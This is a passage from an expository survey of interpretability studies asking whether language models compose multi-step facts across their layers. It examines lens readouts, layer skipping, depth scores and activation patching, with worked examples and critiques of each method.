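The result also fits poorly with the emergence depths. Llama's final answer appears before the first bridge on average, but its early last-token vectors have little effect on the output. GPT-J depends more on those vectors, even though its first bridge emerges well before its answer. Llama's early "Tokyo" may therefore be mostly a by-product of recall that contributes little to the final choice.

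### Other explanations for the reversal

A model could produce an early answer through a shortcut, such as a memorised link from the start of a chain to its end. Liu and colleagues checked that the models could recall each fact in a chain, but this does not rule out such a link. If "Tokyo" really is available at layer 4, the model has had very few layers for four dependent lookups, so it probably reached that early candidate another way. It could still work through the chain in later layers and use the result to choose between candidates, so an early answer does not rule out hidden serial reasoning.

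False hits are a more serious concern because Llama's averages are so low. If an answer appeared by chance in 0.28% of the 96 texts per source layer, and the texts were independent, about 24% of layers would show a false hit, and the average first hit would come at about layer 1/0.24 ≈ 4.2. Chance alone could therefore produce the observed figure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that names of countries and cities are especially likely to appear this way.

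They tried to remove such accidents by keeping only the 10% of texts most similar to the questions. When they applied this filter across the whole dataset, Llama's first bridge emerged at layer 5.9 and its final answer at 5.8, narrowing the gap from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they selected the top 10% separately for each question, the figures were 5.9 and 5.1. The evidence that the final answer emerges before the first bridge is therefore weak. The evidence for the reversal within the last token's column is stronger, since both filters left a gap of about 15 layers between the final answer and the first bridge.

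A better control would count how often "Tokyo" appears in the readout at the end of other questions that ask for the capital of a country. If it appears just as often when the song is by a French singer with a French spouse, the readout reflects the form of the question and a popular answer. A hit requires only one text out of 96 to name Tokyo, so many other capitals could be equally readable at the same layer.

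Small sample size is a weaker explanation. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's four-hop inversion rate is 61% to 77%, so chance is unlikely to explain why most cases are inverted. Chance is a much greater concern for GPT-J's 42 questions.

The comparison across tokens could also make the bridge seem to emerge later than it does. Layers in different columns can be compared, because information needs at least one layer to move between columns, but Liu and colleagues examined only the source entity and the last token. Suppose a question begins with "Imagine" and mentions the performer afterwards. The vector for "Imagine" can't contain anything from the later words, so the model may identify Lennon in the column for "performer" instead. A researcher who checked only the columns for "Imagine" and the last token could miss Lennon where the model actually used him.

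These objections weaken the order test both as evidence for serial reasoning and as evidence against it. The two-hop averages show that bridges often become readable early enough for a later lookup to use, but in a third or more of individual questions, the final answer can become readable before the bridge. Neither result shows which questions the model answered by using the bridge.

### Telling shortcuts from reasoning

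Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, tried to classify individual questions by how much information about the bridge is present, instead of by when it appears. They applied the logit lens at the end of the source entity and took the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens. An entity's attribute rate, AR, is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Their measure, the Attribute Rate Ratio, compares the rates for the bridge and the answer:

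ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer))

A question counts as latent reasoning if the ratio is positive and as a shortcut if it is zero or negative. In LLaMA 2 7B, reasoning questions averaged 58% for the bridge and 38% for the answer, giving log(58/38) ≈ 0.42. Shortcut questions averaged 5% and 35%, giving about −1.9. Words related to the answer were about equally common in both groups, so an early trace of the answer, like those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, is not a reliable sign of a shortcut.

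Across eight models, the ratio agreed with the labels on between 86% and 92% of questions, but the labels came from other indirect tests and may be wrong. A question counted as a shortcut if the model could still answer it with parts hidden. It counted as reasoning if the model failed those tests and named the right bridge when it wrote out its steps. These tests don't detect a model that treats "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation, and a model can write a bridge that it doesn't use when it answers directly.

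The classifier is also less useful for finding reasoning than its accuracy suggests, because shortcuts were much more common. LLaMA 2 7B had 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 reasoning questions. The classifier correctly identified about 288 of the reasoning questions but also misclassified about 182 shortcut questions as reasoning, so only 61% of the questions it classified as reasoning had that label.

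A further experiment gives better support. Yang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text that more often mentioned the source entity together with the answer, which should encourage shortcuts. In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge's attribute rate on former reasoning questions fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate barely changed. The average ratio would then be negative, as the method predicts. However, the researchers acknowledge that the measure has not been rigorously verified.

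When the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the source entity, the layers that mattered most were slightly earlier for shortcuts than for reasoning. A shortcut that needs one fewer lookup would explain this, but questions about better-known facts could show the same difference.

### Two steps defined by examples

A model could always have memorised a direct link from a question about real facts to its answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, instead tested four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 15 two-step tasks. The models had to work out each task from five examples in the prompt. One example might be "fast → Slow", which requires finding the antonym and then capitalising it.

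The researchers blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. If they blocked it from the bottom, the model couldn't learn the task. If they started somewhat higher, it tended to give the intermediate answer, "slow", and if they started higher still, it gave the final answer, "Slow". Accuracy on the intermediate answer fell as accuracy on the final answer rose, so the two curves crossed. The models apparently picked up the antonym rule in lower layers than the capitalisation rule.

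Another test, cross-task patching, checked whether a model represents the two rules separately. The researchers averaged the last token's vector over 100 prompts for the combined task and inserted it into prompts that contained only a new word and no examples. They then measured how much of the benefit of real examples this restored:

strength = (accuracy with the vector − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

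A strength of 1 means the vector worked as well as the examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector from the antonym task reached 0.92 for finding antonyms but only 0.24 for capitalising. The average over both steps of six tasks was 0.66. The researchers used the best layer for each step, so these figures show that the vectors carry reusable rules, but not that the model applies them in order.

In a task that asks for a country's capital in lower case, the logit lens showed the ordinary spelling, such as "Paris", peaking in the middle layers and "paris" overtaking it a few layers later. Other tasks showed a similar pattern. This is direct evidence about the order in which answers appear, but "Paris" may rank highly just because it is the usual spelling and its vector is close to that of "paris".

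In some of these tasks, the two steps also don't depend on each other. A model can compute that its answer should be capitalised before it computes the antonym, and combine the two at the end. The second step depends more clearly on the first when the task is to choose the last of three countries and name its capital, although a model could look up all three capitals in parallel and then choose one.

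An experiment with ordinary instructions shows why different depths don't imply dependence. Yang, Li and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 69 prompts with several requirements, and blocked attention to the requirements from different layers upwards. Its scores for following the required output format rose sharply between layers 17 and 20, while its scores for tone and required content rose more gradually. The model picked up these instructions at different depths, even though it didn't need to settle the tone before choosing the format. The paper also notes that the sharp X pattern is partly due to choosing clearly different steps, and that similar steps may be harder to separate.

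### Arithmetic in Claude

Arithmetic is a stricter test because each operation needs the exact result of the previous one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model correctly answered 49 without writing any steps. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens at the last token and tracked the numbers 21, 42 and 49 across layers, on a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 100 (the last).

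None of the three numbers was visible in roughly the first third of the model. They then rose in rank together until around layer 71, where they separated and 21 reached the top. About eight points later 42 followed, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Claude would not have needed 21 if it had multiplied out the bracket and added 8, 34 and 7, so the readings also suggest that it added the numbers in the bracket first.

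The fact that 49 appears last is weak evidence. As Barez and colleagues note, Jacobian lens readouts collapse towards the model's output in the late layers, so the final answer would probably come last however the model had computed it. The order of 21 and 42 is more informative, because neither is the output. But the researchers examined 25 evenly spaced layers, so the eight-point gap between 21 and 42 spans only two measurement steps.

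In another example, Anthropic asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven". The final layers switched to the rest of "crookedly". The result, "seven", was not the next thing Claude wrote, so the tendency of later layers to represent the next output can't explain why it appeared after "nine".

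The model may not use the numbers even if they appear in the correct order. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes this caveat about its own Jacobian lens readings, which it treats as descriptions of what a vector disposes the model to say. For the Opus example, however, the Anthropic researchers also replaced each number's contribution to the vector with that of another number, without using the lens to construct the replacement. Replacing 21 changed the answer at around layer 71, replacing 42 at around layer 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. The agreement between the two methods is much stronger evidence for successive steps than the order of the readings alone.

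The readable numbers still don't show the whole calculation. When the researchers mapped how readable concepts influenced one another in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same expression, they found that both "doubled" and 21 fed into 42. The model had apparently combined "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it. For the first addition, only the result, 21, was clearly visible. Swapping the readable representations of 4 or 17 for other numbers had almost no effect on the answer, which suggests that Claude added them in a form the lens doesn't capture.

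## Whether longer or harder problems use more layers

Donders added a step to a task and measured how much longer people took. The same subtraction can be applied to layers by comparing the prompts "The spouse of John Lennon is" and "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Both have the same answer, but the second seems to require an extra lookup. If "Yoko Ono" emerged at layer 14 for the first prompt and layer 18 for the second (invented figures), the extra lookup would appear to take four layers. This inference assumes pure insertion, and it also requires some idea of how many layers later an extra step should make the answer emerge. There are two very different theoretical predictions for that number.

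### How many layers eight steps take

Suppose a model has to follow eight links of a chain in a text. It could follow one link per layer, which would take eight layers, and each further link would take one more layer.

A transformer can also work on all its columns at once, as in the faster way to solve a star graph. The first layer finds where each link leads, and every further layer doubles the number of links covered. This takes about log₂ *k* layers for *k* steps:

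| Links to follow | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, one link at a time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Layers, by doubling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task of this kind. Each hop goes from a letter back to its nearest earlier occurrence, then to the letter right after that occurrence. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop goes from the final "a" back to the previous "a", then to the "b" after it. The second hop goes from that "b" back to the previous "b", then to the "c" after it. They constructed a transformer that makes *k* hops in ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, or five layers for eight hops. That is one more than in the table, because the model first has to record which letter precedes each position. They also showed that, if a well-known conjecture about parallel computing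 is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log *k* in transformers of limited width.

Transformers can learn this solution through ordinary training. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters with up to 16 hops. Models with four layers handled up to four hops, models with five layers up to eight, and models with six layers up to 16, as the formula predicts. Their attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate results that doubling would produce.

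The paper cites a 2022 result by Liu and others (not the group that studied layer-order inversion), who showed that transformers can simulate finite-state automata in logarithmic depth. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that may change state with each symbol it reads. A lamp with one switch is a simple example. Suppose someone may have pressed the switch at each of eight moments. To find out whether the lamp is on at the end, a model can work out whether each pair of moments reverses the lamp, combine the pairs into fours, and then combine the two fours. This takes three rounds, while following the lamp from moment to moment would take eight.

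Doubling is harder to apply to facts stored in a model's weights. It works on a string because every intermediate letter has its own column, where the model can compute the next hop in advance. The question about "Imagine" has no column for Lennon, so the model can't look up his wife until it has identified him, unless it retrieves many possible couples at once.

Still, the theory shows that a flat depth curve does not rule out composition (using one step's result in the next). If each added layer can double the number of hops a model combines, going from two hops to four adds only one layer. In an 80-layer model, a researcher would have to detect a shift of about 1% of the model's depth.

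### Skipping layers and erasing tokens

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether harder problems use more depth. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models.

They first examined which layers build on one another, using ten grade-school mathematics problems. They ran each problem normally, then again with one layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. If a later layer ℓ adds the vector *c*ℓ to the residual stream in the normal run and *c*′ℓ after the skip, the effect is

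‖*c*ℓ − *c*′ℓ‖ / ‖*c*ℓ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. An effect of 0 means that layer ℓ did exactly the same thing without the skipped layer. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected them much less, even though it changed the model's predictions about as much.

In a variation of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, except for a few at the very top. They conclude that the layers in the second half mostly refine the prediction of the next token and do not compute results that the model reuses later.

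A second test, residual erasure, measures how many layers the model uses a token for. The researchers replaced the token's vector after a given layer with an average vector, which carries no information about the problem. If the answer doesn't change, the model no longer needed that token after that layer. If the model did the operations of a calculation in sequence across its layers, the numbers for later operations should matter until higher layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem mattered about equally until the middle of the model. The pattern for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the model again showed no sign of useful computation on the question's tokens. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but how many they used did not depend on the number of steps in the problem.

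Erasure alone can't rule out step-by-step calculation. A model could copy all the numbers to the last column by the middle layers and then do the operations there one after another, in which case the original tokens would all stop mattering at about the same layer. The skipping experiment makes this less likely. Later layers would depend heavily on earlier ones in such a calculation, but in the second half of the model they mostly didn't.

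### The depth score

To compare many problems, Csordás and colleagues summarised the importance of all the layers in one number. If *e*ℓ is the importance of layer ℓ, measured by the effect of skipping it on later tokens, the depth score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

*d* = Σ ℓ *e*ℓ / Σ *e*ℓ

In a model with four layers of importance 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2. If the importances were 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, the score would be 3. Problems for which later layers are more important therefore have higher scores.

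Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for 20 random problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and for 20 random questions with each number of hops in MQuAKE. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. The result was the same for Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models. They infer that the models process everything with a fixed amount of computation, rather than breaking a problem into parts, solving them and combining the solutions.

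That conclusion is too strong for the data, because the score is insensitive to small shifts. Suppose that layers 1 to 40 of an 80-layer model are equally important for an easy question, and that a harder one also uses layers 41 to 44. The score rises only from 20.5 to 22.5. If the harder question needs just one more layer, as it might under doubling, the score rises by 0.5. With 20 questions per group and a standard deviation of three layers between questions (an invented but plausible figure), the standard error of the difference between two groups is

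3 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.95

A rise of two layers would be barely detectable, and a rise of half a layer would be invisible.

The score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it misses much of the work when the model retrieves an answer within the last column and writes it immediately. The MATH levels only approximate the number of steps, since a problem can be hard because it needs an unusual idea rather than a long calculation. The number of hops in MQuAKE is a better measure, but a random sample can include four-hop questions that the model gets wrong, perhaps because it never attempted the later hops.

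The flat curves are good evidence that these models do not use a large block of extra layers for every extra step, but weak evidence against composition. In Claude Opus 4.5, replacing the intermediate results 21 and 42 in a calculation changed the answer at successive depths, so at least one model uses intermediate results in order.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found that removing or swapping many of a model's layers did little damage on most tasks but hurt performance on mathematics. One group removed half of a model's layers without significantly affecting its score on a broad test of knowledge, but its performance on mathematics fell. Mathematics may thus depend on more layers than general knowledge does, even if hard mathematics does not depend on more layers than easy mathematics.

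### Models trained on arithmetic from scratch

Csordás and colleagues also found a contrasting result in small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic. The models included standard transformers and MoEUT, a looped design, and in all of them the later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, especially when it was trained to predict only the answers and not the questions.

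One possible reason is that a question such as "What is 37 times 4?" is mostly unpredictable, so a model that has to predict its words uses layers to estimate many probabilities. On one set of problems longer than those in training, MoEUT's accuracy rose from 36% to 63% when it no longer had to predict the questions, while the standard transformer's rose only from 41% to 48%.

The evidence on depth comes from four examples the researchers inspected by hand, so it shows that transformers can learn to use more layers for later steps, but not how often they do. Together with the results of Sanford and colleagues, it suggests that the flat curves come from how large language models learn rather than from a limit of the architecture.

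Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic greatly raised an aggregate measure of depth, but the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Erasure showed that the model still used the numbers in parallel. Such a measure can therefore rise even if the model has not learned to calculate in more steps.

Layer numbers are also hard to compare between models. The researchers trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. This was only one pair of models, but it suggests that an answer can emerge ten layers later in a deeper model without taking more steps.

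### Early guesses and later refinement

Depth varies with what the model is about to write. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They describe a "guess-then-refine" process in which the early layers predict common words and the later layers replace them with words that fit the text.

In Pythia's first layer, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases. These tokens made up only about a third of final predictions, and around 80% of the early predictions changed by the last layer. A model with no information about a text would do best to predict a common token such as "the", so we would expect this pattern from layers that have gathered little context.

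The guesses could also come from the lens, since its training may lead it to output common words whenever a vector contains no useful information. Gupta and colleagues trained another version in which the most frequent token had a thousand times less influence, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a simple training bias unlikely, but it shows only that the early vectors contain little that points to another word, not that the model itself uses "the" as a first guess.

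The distinction matters for Gupta and colleagues' comparison of word types. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 in Pythia and Llama 3, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. They interpret this as the models using less computation for easier words. But if the lens shows "the" at layer 1 for almost every text, "the" will seem to emerge at layer 1 whenever it is the right answer. Requiring the word to stay at the top doesn't help if the early guess never changes. Part of the gap between "the" and a noun may therefore arise because the lens shows "the" by default.

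Their results on facts show that the length of an answer can greatly affect the layer at which it emerges. In Pythia, one-token answers reached the top rank at around layer 15 on average, but the first token of a longer answer did so only at around layer 25. In three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens emerged at around layers 27, 20 and 12. Once a model has written "New York", for example, "City" is easy to predict. A researcher who compared one-hop questions with short answers to two-hop questions with long ones could easily find a ten-layer difference unrelated to the second hop. Comparing two questions that both lead to Yoko Ono avoids this problem.

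The strongest evidence for successive phases comes from multiple-choice questions. The lens showed the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, reaching the top of the ranking within the first half of the model, and later layers then reordered them. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens. They took a vector from a run in which Pythia judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it into a run on a question with options A to D. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they inserted it in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

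The change happened close to the layer the lens had indicated, so the lens was detecting a real change in the model. The experiment shows that the model fixes the type of answer around the middle layers. It doesn't show that the model needs the list of options before it can start working out which is right. The model could fix the type and work out the right answer in parallel, then combine the results later.

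### Fixed roles for different layers

Answers may also emerge late because of how models divide work between layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original predictions, except when the change affected the first layer or, in some models, the last. Based on this and other measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of processing.

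In the first stage, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. In the second, it builds up information about them, and the logit lens shows very little progress towards the next token. The third stage begins about halfway through the layers, when the model starts to turn this information into predictions. Neurons that promote particular words become common in this stage and are most numerous about 85% of the way through the layers. In the last stage, neurons that suppress words outnumber those that promote them and adjust the final probabilities.

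*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) supports a fixed role for the earliest layers. It traces how Llama 2 7B assembles English words from fragments and locates the process at layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the feed-forward network then combines the signal with that last fragment.

Because of these roles, two answers can emerge at the same depth even when one took more reasoning steps. For example, a 32-layer model might find the answer to a one-hop question at layer 6 and the answer to a two-hop question at layer 12, but only start to turn information into predictions at layer 16. A lens that measures closeness to the output may then first show both answers at layer 18. The difference in emergence depth would be zero, although the two-hop answer took six more layers to compute. Emergence depth would reveal the extra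 step only if that step finished after layer 16.

The stages describe averages over a million tokens of ordinary text. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can be active at once, and that particular kinds of tokens may go through them differently. They also tested no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Even so, a late answer should not count as evidence of a long calculation unless the same answer emerges earlier for a simpler question. A probe could also help, since it doesn't need the answer to be in output format.

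### Settling depth as a measure of effort

Some researchers use late settling as a direct measure of how hard a model is thinking. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* introduces the deep-thinking ratio, which is the share of tokens in a response that settle near the top of the stack. For a response of *T* tokens from a model with *L* layers, let *c*t be the settling depth of token *t*. The ratio is

DTR = (number of tokens with *c*t ≥ ⌈*ρL*⌉) / *T*

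With *ρ* set to 0.85, a token in a 36-layer model counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. A 200-token response with 50 such tokens has a ratio of 0.25. In one example, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while the results of calculations settled late. The answer, 13, settled in earlier layers when the model wrote it again, which makes sense because the model could then copy it.

The study sampled 25 responses per question from eight variants of open reasoning models, on four sets of competition mathematics and science questions. It sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and correlated each group's ratio with its accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and question set, and was negative in only two. The correlation between the number of tokens in a response and accuracy averaged −0.594, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often.

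Each correlation uses only five points, so one of 0.687 or stronger, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in five. The consistency across 30 of the 32 combinations is much more convincing than any single correlation, although the combinations are not independent because they share models and questions.

A higher ratio predicts higher accuracy, but the study did not test whether the ratio rises with the number of reasoning steps. If harder questions made more tokens settle late, and each group mixed easy and hard questions, groups with high ratios should instead tend to be less accurate. The ratio may also partly reflect style. Rambling responses contain many function words, which settle early and lower the ratio, and long responses were less accurate regardless.

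Another result in the paper makes style a more likely explanation. The authors used the ratio to select the better half of 48 responses to each question from a 2025 mathematics competition, then took a majority vote among them. Calculating the ratio from only the first 50 tokens gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for whole responses. Responses averaged about 6,400 tokens, so the model had written very little of its calculation by then.

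Late settling is also too common to be a sign of a difficult token. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (November 2026) reports that in five of six open models, more than half of all tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled 87% of the way up the 24 layers, leaving only about three layers in which a harder token could settle later. The spread of candidate words had already narrowed in the middle layers, before the top word became fixed.

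The study used only nine prompts, and some of the models got stuck in loops. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the six models in which fewer than half of the tokens settled late, and one of its 2,048-token texts contained only 45 different tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the repetition could explain why its tokens settled earlier. But gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself a lot, and its tokens settled the latest of all, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

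### Comparisons with human processing times

If depth measures effort, it might predict how long people take on the same material. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) tested this with 18 language models and two vision models. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, people asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield.

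One measure, time to decision, is the layer from which the model consistently ranks the right answer above the wrong one. Another is how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer across its layers. Both were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer. When the answer was a city, OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, typically ranked the wrong city higher in the middle layers and the right one higher in later layers. The smallest model ranked the wrong city higher throughout, while the largest always ranked the right one higher.

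Hu and colleagues then predicted people's accuracy and response times from the model's final probabilities. Adding measures from the intermediate layers improved the predictions in many cases. Larger models were not always better predictors. The researchers compared only summaries of processing across all the layers and did not match particular layers to particular moments in human thought.

An answer can emerge at a later layer without an extra reasoning step. Finding the capital of Illinois takes one lookup, as does finding the capital of France, but Springfield emerges later than Paris because it competes with Chicago. The answer to a two-hop question may also emerge later because the question brings up more wrong candidates. Subtracting the one-hop depth from the two-hop depth would then wrongly count this delay as a second lookup.

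In November 2026, Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, looked for a similar link in reading. They used eight collections of English reading times, with 81,957 words in total, and ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. For each word, they followed its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, from layer to layer. If *s*i is the surprisal after layer *i* and *v*i is the relative depth of the midpoint between layers *i* − 1 and *i*, the word's resolution depth is

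*D* = Σ *v*i |*s*i − *s*i−1| / Σ |*s*i − *s*i−1|

Suppose a word's surprisal in a model with four layers goes from 10 to 4, 2, 2 and 2. Most of the change happens early, so *D* is 0.19. If the surprisal instead goes from 10 to 10, 10, 8 and 2, *D* is 0.81, although the word ends up equally predictable.

People read words with a high resolution depth, and the words that followed them, more slowly than equally surprising words with a lower depth. Adding *D* improved the prediction of reading times only about 2% as much as adding surprisal did, and the improvement varied so much between collections that its average was not significant. The results were more consistent when Riccio and Maturo compared *D* with a version calculated after shuffling the layers, which *D* outperformed in seven of the eight collections.

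Settling depth, in contrast, did not improve the predictions when used alone. This is evidence against treating a single settling layer as a general measure of effort, or at least of the effort that slows readers down. Words that resolved late were also more often function words than those that resolved early, the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Riccio and Maturo compared words with similar surprisal. Most function words are easier to predict than nouns, but when predictability is equal, there is little reason to expect nouns to need more layers.

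Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for the link with reading. People may take longer over words whose prediction requires more computation, or the intermediate layers may help estimate how predictable a word is to a human reader, whose expectations differ from the model's final output. Depth would be a sign of extra work only under the first explanation, and even then the work could be parallel. Riccio and Maturo call for experiments that vary the computation a prediction requires while keeping its probability fixed.

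### An additive-factors test with layers

None of these studies uses Sternberg's additive-factors design. One could cross a tempting wrong answer with an extra lookup by naming a state either directly or by its nickname, such as "the Prairie State" for Illinois and "the Bay State" for Massachusetts. The following emergence depths are invented:

| | Boston (largest city in its state) | Springfield (competes with Chicago) |
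|---|---|---|
| State named directly | 15 | 20 |
| State given by nickname | 18 | 23 |

The nickname adds three layers in both columns, so the contrast is 15 − 20 − 18 + 23 = 0. This would fit two separate processes, one that identifies the state and one that selects the city. Each answer appears in both rows, so differences between the words "Boston" and "Springfield" can't produce the nickname's effect.

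The fixed roles of layers could still distort the result. If no answer can emerge before layer 17, Boston will emerge at layer 17 instead of 15 when the question names the state. The contrast is then 17 − 20 − 18 + 23 = 2, so the two factors seem to interact even though the underlying steps are the same. A researcher would need to choose questions whose answers all emerge well after the earliest possible layer, or use a probe that can detect answers in earlier layers.

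## Whether the model uses the intermediate answers that can be read

A readout can show "John Lennon" in a lower layer than "Yoko Ono" even if the model never used his name to find hers. Anthropic compares an unused intermediate answer to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test whether the model uses the intermediate answer, a researcher has to change it inside the model and see whether the final answer changes to match.

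In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a word can be readable but have no effect on the task at hand. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave the model eight short passages that never named their own language. For a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's vectors, Claude named the language as French, and when asked for an author who wrote in it, changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

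A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at roughly the right width, so it must keep track of line length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens as it wrote. When the researchers asked about the length, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with ones in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not move the line breaks.

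### Copying, swapping and removing

Much of the work on this problem uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The bridge entity is Texas and the answer is Austin. With Oakland in place of Dallas, the bridge entity is California and the answer is Sacramento.

In activation patching, a researcher runs both prompts, copies the vector for "Oakland" at some layer over the vector for "Dallas" at the same layer, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now answers "Sacramento", the copied vector carried information that determines the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes a common variant that starts from an altered prompt the model gets wrong and restores one vector from the normal run. If this restores the answer, the vector was enough to repair the computation. Patching in the opposite direction, as Liu and colleagues did with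 their noisy runs, shows whether the model needed the vector.

The copied vector contains everything the model has worked out about Oakland, not just its state. One control is to copy from a prompt about Houston, which is also in Texas, and check that the answer remains Austin. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used this kind of control on chains of ten facts. The final answer stayed the same in at least 98% of cases when the copied vector carried the same intermediate entity, reached by a different route. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), which patches written steps, lists further controls, including patching at a random position, inserting an entity from an unrelated question, and patching after the model has given its answer.

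A concept swap changes much less of the vector. Let *o* be the direction that stands for the old word, Texas, and *n* the direction for the new one, California, each with length 1. If *h* is the original vector and *s* is the strength of the edit, the new vector is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*o*)*o* + *s*|*h*·*o*|*n*

The product *h*·*o* measures how much "Texas" the vector contains. The edit removes that amount and adds *s* times as much "California". Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first for Texas and the second for California. Then (3, 0.5) becomes (0, 3.5) at strength 1 and (0, 12.5) at strength 4. The usual control is an edit of the same size in a random direction, since any large change might disturb the answer. Counting only answers that fit the new concept also helps, because a general disturbance would rarely produce "Sacramento".

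Ablation removes a concept without adding another. The main risk is that the edit damages the model in general, so researchers also need to test tasks that it shouldn't affect. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic researchers removed the ten most active Jacobian lens directions at every token across a band of layers, leaving out directions for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on grade-school mathematics fell much less when Claude could write out its steps than when it couldn't. The two-hop questions clearly depend on something in these directions, but removing ten at once can't show that it is the bridge entity.

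### Strengthening the bridge

An early large-scale test strengthened the models' representation of the intermediate answer, or bridge entity, instead of replacing it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave three LLaMA 2 models 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

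For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of Wonder's name. This probability was higher than in a prompt that named a different song or relation, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'", in about 70% of cases, against 50% by chance. In the 7B model, the rate for changed songs peaked at 71% in the last layer, when no layers remain for another lookup.

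For the second hop, they edited the model's vectors to increase Wonder's probability and compared the model's output with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The edit made the two outputs more similar in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But if the two effects were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, so the joint figure adds no evidence beyond the two separate results.

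The results vary widely between types of question. For up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. The first-hop effect became more common in larger models, but the second-hop effect did not. Because the test counts only the direction of a change, a tiny shift in the probabilities counts as much as a new answer. The test provides good evidence that these models often identify the bridge, but weak evidence that the bridge usually determines their answers.

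### Dallas, Texas and Austin

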